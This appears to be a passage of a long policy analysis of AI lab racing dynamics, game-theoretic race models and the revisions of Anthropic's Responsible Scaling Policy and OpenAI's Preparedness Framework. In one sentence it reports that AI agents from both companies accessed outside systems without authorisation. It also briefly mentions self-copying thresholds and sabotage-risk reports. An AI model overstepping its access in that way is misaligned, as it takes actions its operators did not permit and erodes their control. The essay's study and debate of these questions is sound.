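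The evaluator pledge is a clearer example. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not anyone else did. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), an NPR report, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI shortly afterwards. By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

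Altman also wrote that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Jacob Coxon's resignation a few days earlier had put both companies under pressure, as had the Hugging Face attack before that. So Amodei can't take all the credit for OpenAI's interest in slowing down. But Altman adopted Anthropic's specific idea, down to the phrase "employee-like access", which looks very much like the race to the top.

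The other labs did less. Musk and Hassabis only endorsed the call, and Hassabis added that the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Zvi judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI eventually signed fell short of Altman's promise.

Working with evaluators takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it doesn't slow a lab's training. Anthropic's November concessions did slow its training. OpenAI didn't match them that day, and instead published its proposal to limit superintelligence within hours. OpenAI's own training delays came earlier, after its agents caused trouble. Accidents seem to have done more than Anthropic's example to move OpenAI towards slower training.

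Companies other than Anthropic can also set the example. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reported that Altman wants other companies to learn from OpenAI's new practice of writing a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability significantly. Amodei has said that Anthropic sometimes follows when a rival does something great. The race to the top is real, but the evidence for it is strongest for practices that require little sacrifice.

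Amodei admits that while a leading lab does more to raise its rivals' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence so that it can race to the top on safety, and is drawing its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the standards at the top were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but Zvi thinks they are nowhere near high enough. If he's right, rivals who copy everything Anthropic does will still build something they can't control, and will do so sooner.

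Zvi also points to a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence from second place. Amodei would presumably reply that the lost influence matters. His evidence is that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety. That shows the company was willing to make sacrifices for its principles, but not how much faster the others went as a result.

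### If one lab stopped

Amodei says Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to start a race. The release of ChatGPT started one anyway, and Anthropic's restraint doesn't seem to have given the world much extra time.

The same episode suggests that a lab can wait without permanently losing its place. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences, yet in September 2026 NPR described Anthropic and OpenAI as the makers of the most capable AI systems. But catching up may be harder now that models do so much of the work of building their successors, and in 2022 Anthropic only delayed a product while continuing its research.

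Only a few months usually separate the American labs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the gaps are this small, another company would soon build whatever Anthropic declined to build. One lab is therefore less likely to protect the world by leaving, but it also speeds up progress by only a few months if it stays, unless its presence makes the other labs hurry.

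Some of Anthropic's strongest critics accept part of this defence. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China were determined to race, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. He therefore agrees that a determined rival can be a reason to continue, but he thinks no one has yet tried hard enough to find out how determined the rivals are.

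It is harder to establish whether they would also be less careful. Amodei left OpenAI because he and his future co-founders at Anthropic felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously, and he has described the years since as almost a side-by-side experiment. The results are mixed. Anthropic published the first scaling policy and kept Mythos from the public, but agents from both companies have accessed outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI was the first of the two to announce a delay in training. Anthropic may well be the more careful company, but the defence is much weaker if the difference is small.

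Every lab can also give the same excuse. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi read a January 2026 essay by Amodei as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. If each company reasons this way, the prediction that others will go ahead comes true even if all of them would rather slow down. Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can hold safety talks, while Altman says companies should start without one. Coxon told readers that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable.

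### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why companies that all want to avoid disaster might still take dangerous risks. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability matters a lot and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

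A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Against that, in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway, its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause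 a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost:

*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is higher.

When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, *s* is 1 for two teams, and neither takes any risk. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams take more risk only because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by cutting corners.

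If every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own *Δ* lower, which leaves it with a success chance of *s* − *Δ*. If it gives up, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gives up as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader can't set its safety above that level without losing its lead, so a leader with a close rival has to take large risks to stay ahead.

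In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weaker teams gamble more. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
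| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for instance, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

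Information raises the risk because a team that knows where it stands can tell when a gamble is worth taking. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace might therefore lead a worried rival to cut corners. But the model covers only knowledge of capability. Evaluators can also tell rivals whether a lab is keeping its safety promises, which might make those rivals less inclined to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

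On its face, the model weakens Anthropic's defence. In the simplest case, with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50% if one of five teams leaves the race. Halving enmity among five teams has a larger effect, cutting the risk from 60% to 20%. That gives some support to Zvi, who agrees with Amodei about restricting chip exports but thinks Amodei's adversarial way of talking about authoritarian states makes a good outcome less likely.

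But the model has no careful lab. All of its teams have the same values and respond to the same pressures, so it makes no difference which one leaves. If one team instead insisted on complete safety while the other four stayed at a safety level of 0.4, it would win about 3% of races rather than 20%. A lab in that position could do little good through its own caution and would need to change what the others do.

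In the model, no team can publish a safety method that makes everyone's AI safer, or recruit staff by being careful. Readers discussing the paper under *AI arms race* on LessWrong suggested adding a government regulator, and one pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful, which gives teams their own reason to take precautions. The model's race also ends with one winner and a single chance of disaster, whereas real labs have had accidents along the way. Amodei cited one of these, the Hugging Face attack, as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues intended the model to be simple, and they listed several possible refinements, including levels of enmity that vary between teams.

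### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple inequality can bring the careful lab back into the analysis. I made it up as an illustration, and neither Anthropic nor its critics use it. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if the careful lab leads when it matters most, and *b* the chance if another lab leads. Let *q* be the chance that staying in the race changes who leads, and *d* the loss from the faster race that the lab's presence causes.

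If the lab stops, the chance of a good outcome is *b*. If it stays, the chance is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* − *d*. Staying is therefore better only if

*q*(*a* − *b*) > *d*.

Roger Dearnaley, who defended Anthropic in the comments under StanislavKrym's post, supplied some figures for *a* and *b*. He supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and about 60% if someone else does, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. With his figures the condition becomes 0.2*q* > *d*. If Anthropic's staying were certain to decide who leads, and cost nothing in speed, the gain would be the full 20 points. More plausible values make it much smaller, and sometimes negative. The table shows the net effect of staying, in percentage points:

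| Chance that staying changes who leads (*q*) | *d* = 1 point | *d* = 3 points | *d* = 6 points | *d* = 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | −1 | −4 | −10 |
| 20% | +3 | +1 | −2 | −8 |
| 50% | +9 | +7 | +4 | −2 |

If Anthropic and OpenAI are the only serious contenders and evenly matched, *q* might be around 50%. With five evenly matched contenders, it might be 20%. The value of *d* depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrives because the lab stayed, and on how much good the lost preparation time would have done. If an extra year of preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome by six percentage points, a lab that brings powerful AI forward by two months lowers that chance by one point, and a lab that brings it forward by two years lowers it by twelve. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to know which column applies.

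The gap between *a* and *b* is just as uncertain. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first. With Dearnaley's 60% for everyone else, the gap is 39 points, and staying looks good in most of the table. Someone who thinks Anthropic's precautions are hopelessly inadequate might put the gap at five points. Then even a 50% chance of deciding who leads reduces the risk by only 2.5 points, and a modest amount of extra speed cancels that benefit. The people who decide whether Anthropic stays are also the people most likely to believe it is careful, so they should probably be suspicious of a large gap.

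The inequality so far ignores the race to the top. If the careful lab's example improves the odds under other leaders by *r*, the condition becomes

*q*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*r* > *d*.

A lab that probably won't lead can do more good by improving everyone else's odds than by changing who leads. With Dearnaley's figures, a 10% chance of changing who leads adds 2 points, and improving everyone else's odds by three points adds another 2.7.

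It also shows why Zvi's remark about second place matters, because a case against stopping doesn't establish that a lab should lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leading gives *q* = 50% and *d* = 12 points, following closely gives *q* = 20% and *d* = 4 points, and the lab's example is worth three points either way. Leading is then half a point worse than stopping, while following closely is 2.4 points better than stopping. Amodei would say that the example is worth less from a lab that follows.

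Anthropic once behaved more like a follower. In 2023 it said it had used the first Claude for safety research and deployed it only after the gap to the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress. By 2026 it was ahead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company much of "a several-month model lead". Dearnaley thinks a lab with Anthropic's aims should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. By that standard, a lab with a lead of several months had been going faster than it needed to for a while.

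## Promises to pause and how they were revised

A lab can continue capability research while making a conditional promise to pause. It names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and agrees to halt training or release if a model gains that capability before the matching safeguards are ready.

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It classed its own models at the time as ASL-2. A model that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe would be ASL-3, which required better security against theft and better defences against misuse. Anthropic said it would pause if it became able to build bigger models before it could meet the safety standard they required.

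The promise also depended on tests that gave warning early enough. Anthropic tracked the growth of its models in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could then be at most four times that level by the next, which is still below the dangerous level of six times.

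### The 2023 debate

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and that October supporters and critics argued about it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the policies "pauses done right". He argued that an ordinary call for a pause doesn't specify what would end it, whereas a conditional policy tells a lab what it must do to resume. He also argued that labs would accept a conditional policy more readily, since it would demand little of them until dangerous models arrived, and that governments could later make it compulsory.

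Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong". In established risk management, a company first decides what probability of disaster it will accept and then shows that its risk stays below that level. Anthropic had listed dangerous capabilities without giving any probability. Campos also thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading because it assumed that scaling could be responsible.

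Christiano and Karnofsky supported conditional promises more cautiously. Christiano thought a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but he didn't expect governments to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. Karnofsky hoped conditional promises would appeal to people who disagreed about how close the danger was. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away gives up little by promising to stop when it arrives.

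Campos was right that the lack of an agreed probability left a gap. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for a new model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With an agreed probability, Anthropic would have known how much doubt was too much, though it would still have lacked the evidence.

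In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, pointed to the bold type on the policy's second page, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". Zvi reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that Hubinger saw a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, opened a prediction market on whether that would happen. By April 2026 the market's estimate was about 0%.

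### An unwritten promise about the frontier

Some people who distrusted the RSP thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capability. They offered this as a reason to worry less about their working there. Zvi had the same impression.

The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 revived the question, because it was by some measures the strongest public model. When Habryka confronted Anthropic employees about what he saw as a broken promise, many denied that the company had broken one. He says that in almost every conversation, they told him that the RSP, unlike the vague things people had said about the frontier, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

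Habryka admits that the evidence for the frontier promise is mostly private. Zvi allows that Anthropic may never have strictly made the promise, and that the claim may have grown as people repeated it. He still blames the company, because it should have known that people were relying on the promise when they chose jobs and decided whether to support Anthropic, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected them. In 2023, Anthropic made a much narrower written statement, that it generally didn't publish capability research.

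Some employees probably gave this assurance, since several people remember it, but nobody can now establish its terms, such as whether it ruled out training the strongest model or only being the first to release it. The RSP, by contrast, had a text that outsiders could compare with the next version.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it admitted that it hadn't fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the required sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

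Three days hardly matter, but the margin ensured a warning before the danger. Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such predictions with confidence, and it dropped the number. It also doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of tests, from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

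Version 2.0 also changed what would trigger stronger safeguards. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have required ASL-3 protections. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those protections and should prompt more testing instead. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, an ability it had come to see as a greater concern.

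Anthropic also widened an escape clause in its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, but it made every safeguard in the policy depend on what rivals did.

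Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would define ASL-4 by the time it built an ASL-3 model. It removed this promise in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect at the end of March 2025. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary of version 2.1 on its website mentions the new review but not the promise it replaced. The change drew attention only in May, when the journalist Garrison Lovely reported it as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

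The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic had given up a promise that its critics valued. Hubinger had cited it in 2023 as evidence that the policy had firm stopping points. Without the promise, Anthropic could reach one level of danger before it had said what would make it stop at the next.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders, or from any insider working for a foreign state. It argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by using a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and will have trouble persuading anyone that the timing was a coincidence.

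Anthropic's policy came closest to working as designed with the release of Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that its modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make something like COVID. Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, so it released the model with stronger protections and didn't need to pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

The next threshold was harder to judge. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

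Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such commitment. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

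Anthropic's plans for what it will do on its own are fairly modest. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish regular Risk Reports on its models (including some it uses only internally), and keep a public list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, before a developer goes ahead with AI that can automate research, it should make a strong argument that even a top state's spies couldn't steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic had previously treated that level of security as its own future obligation.

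Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it, but now it starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any protection already in place. The change weakened what it had promised to do later, when the danger would be greater.

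The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
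| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but doesn't have to delay anything.

These rules don't cover the situation labs are most likely to face, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so it doesn't have to wait. Even when it leads, it can stop waiting once the lead is gone, so a lab that is three months ahead promises a delay of about three months at most, however long it would take to make the model safe.

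The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic will also count the bar as met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, AI doing AI research is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

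METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace comes very close to this threshold. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it compares Anthropic with its own recent past, when AI was already helping. In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. The company could probably defend a decision either way, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrain it.

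Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when no rule required it to. Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it could, and now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It chose to pause in November 2026, when it postponed pre-training its next model until January, a step that Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) describes as precautionary.

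| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Looser testing rules, a threshold for AI research, a wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
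| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; confirmation that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say over outside reviews for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording of the AI research threshold; unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

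### The case for the change

Kaplan gave TIME the company's reasons, which Zvi quotes. Anthropic "felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and Kaplan didn't think commitments by one company made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would probably lose its relevance as a company that understands the frontier. He denied that this was a U-turn, and promised that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better.

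This is the argument from rivals again, and Anthropic could have used it just as well in 2023, when it made the promise. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a fuller defence. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after advising it on the policy, and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to give regulators practices they could copy, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks the old RSP partly succeeded by those standards. He credits it with Anthropic's strong defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. Those defences required work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts they would have cooperated so well without a public target.

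Karnofsky thinks the later targets did harm because Anthropic had no realistic way to meet them. Its leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers by then. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He cites RAND, a research institute, which judged that the highest level of security isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

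A target that nobody can meet also distorts the evidence. If declaring a model dangerous would force Anthropic to stop, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to find that it isn't quite dangerous. Karnofsky argues that staff can be more honest in a Risk Report because an alarming conclusion carries no drastic penalty. He is probably right about the incentive, but under the new policy Anthropic could publish an honest and alarming report and then carry on.

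He also doubts that a unilateral pause would work as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and that a company loses that credibility if it drops out. He believes a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He won't turn the document into a commitment because the decision would depend on politics and on who finds the evidence convincing, and he doesn't trust himself to specify those things in advance.

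### What employees had told people

Many replies on LessWrong were about what Anthropic had let people believe. Habryka wrote that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company to the mast, meaning that the company couldn't abandon its commitments later even if it wanted to. Some had also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He exempted Karnofsky, who he said had been clear and consistent throughout.

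Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or who had made important decisions because of it. Hubinger said that in 2023 he had only been explaining what the policy's limits were, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka found this absurd, since a company that can change its conditions for stopping at any time hasn't committed to stopping. The commenter aysja added that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause, and that some had chosen careers because of that commitment.

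The best evidence for the critics comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement. He conceded that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgement, including his own. He disagreed with the critics on some details. He thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, and that the frontier assurance had mattered more for recruitment than the RSP. He also said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

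The two sides drew opposite lessons about politics. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money went into plans built on tests and conditional commitments, when it could have gone into persuading governments to limit AI training directly. One person who had disagreed with him in 2023 wrote that Habryka's view had held up better than their own. Karnofsky thinks governments' lack of interest counts even more against those who wanted an immediate pause, since he has seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs.

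He may be right that a direct campaign would also have failed, but Anthropic had some influence over the political climate that it cited as a reason for retreating. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, wasn't angry about the weaker policy but asked why Amodei kept telling the public that a pause was unrealistic. McInnis argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up protections it believed in, the company should have been shouting about it.

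### Whether it was better to say so

Zvi thinks Anthropic broke its promises and was right to announce it. He says the company already seemed to be deciding releases by whether its own arguments sounded reasonable. If it was never going to keep the commitment, he argues, admitting this early showed more integrity than breaking it silently later, and was better than rewriting the policy just before a release that the old version would have blocked. He still wants the company to lose trust for breaking its promises. He suggests that it say it intends to do things it can revise, instead of saying it has "committed" to them.

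Habryka, too, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers so unworkable that the company should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. But he thinks stopping only because of the RSP would look as if the company had promised something foolish by accident and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

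The critics worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company still largely evaluates itself. They also worry about the eleven other companies that have published similar policies, many based on Anthropic's, which might now weaken their own without adding any new reports. If Anthropic's problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, the critics think it should campaign much harder for regulation that stops everyone.

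The reply that Anthropic was only being honest is a good defense of its decision to change the policy in 2026, but it doesn't address the years in which employees used the old version to reassure people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Thomas that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas accepted some of this but disputed the point about regulation. He argued that testing a rule at a company first is useful because the rule may turn out to be bad.

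### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

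OpenAI's clause is in one respect tighter than Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, which applied as soon as a rival was about to cross a threshold and didn't require Anthropic to remain the more careful of the two. But Anthropic's clause did require it to lobby for regulation. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic no longer promises its most demanding safeguards, so it no longer needs an escape clause for them. OpenAI, at least on paper, still starts from the stricter standard and has to justify departing from it.

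Both companies rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a lab adds to what others have already created. The reasoning is sound for one lab on one occasion. If a careless company has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model with somewhat better protections may add little danger. But if every lab reasons this way, each lowers its standards to slightly above those of the most careless company, which in effect sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

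Anthropic added some requirements for itself in version 3.0. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are just as dangerous, the Risk Report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' precautions and what it has done to warn the public. These disclosures would make the decision embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

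### Why these promises are hard to keep

A company keeps a burdensome promise only if breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. In 2023 a pause was hypothetical, so Anthropic gave up little by adopting the RSP. By 2026 Anthropic could have lost its lead and a great deal of revenue by pausing, while backing out would still bring mostly bad press and anger from people who had believed the promise. Zvi points out that this anger was the only enforcement the policy ever had. Karnofsky treats people's tendency to see hard commitments in the RSP as a reason to remove those commitments, which Zvi finds strange.

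A company that can rewrite its promise can also reduce the penalty for abandoning it by announcing the revision before it is in breach. Karnofsky objects that revising the RSP was much harder than this suggests, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. But most of the obstacles were inside Anthropic. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

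A promise that nobody could revise would also have problems, because people who write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of them wrong. Under such a promise, Anthropic would still be testing every three months, which it found made the tests worse, and treating self-copying as a trigger for protections it now considers unnecessary. It could also have had to stop for years while a less careful company took the lead. Karnofsky says the old security targets directed effort towards a few impressive measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's computers, when broader work might have protected more.

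This is a good argument for letting someone change the rules, but it doesn't follow that the company should change them itself. An outside body could correct a bad test without having a stake in the next release. Anthropic similarly writes in its current policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he hopes to formalise the company's newest voluntary steps over time.

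For now, Zvi Mowshowitz has more faith in a lab that takes a stand today than in one that promises to take a stand later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, says that as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something expensive for safety later backed out when the time came. The one exception he names is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the agreement.

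## Whether labs kept their smaller promises

Labs have also made promises that are much less demanding than a halt in training. They have offered safety researchers a share of their computing power, agreed to publish reports, and invited outsiders to look at their work. Some of these promises came with a number or a date, so it is possible to check whether the lab kept them.

### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

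On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

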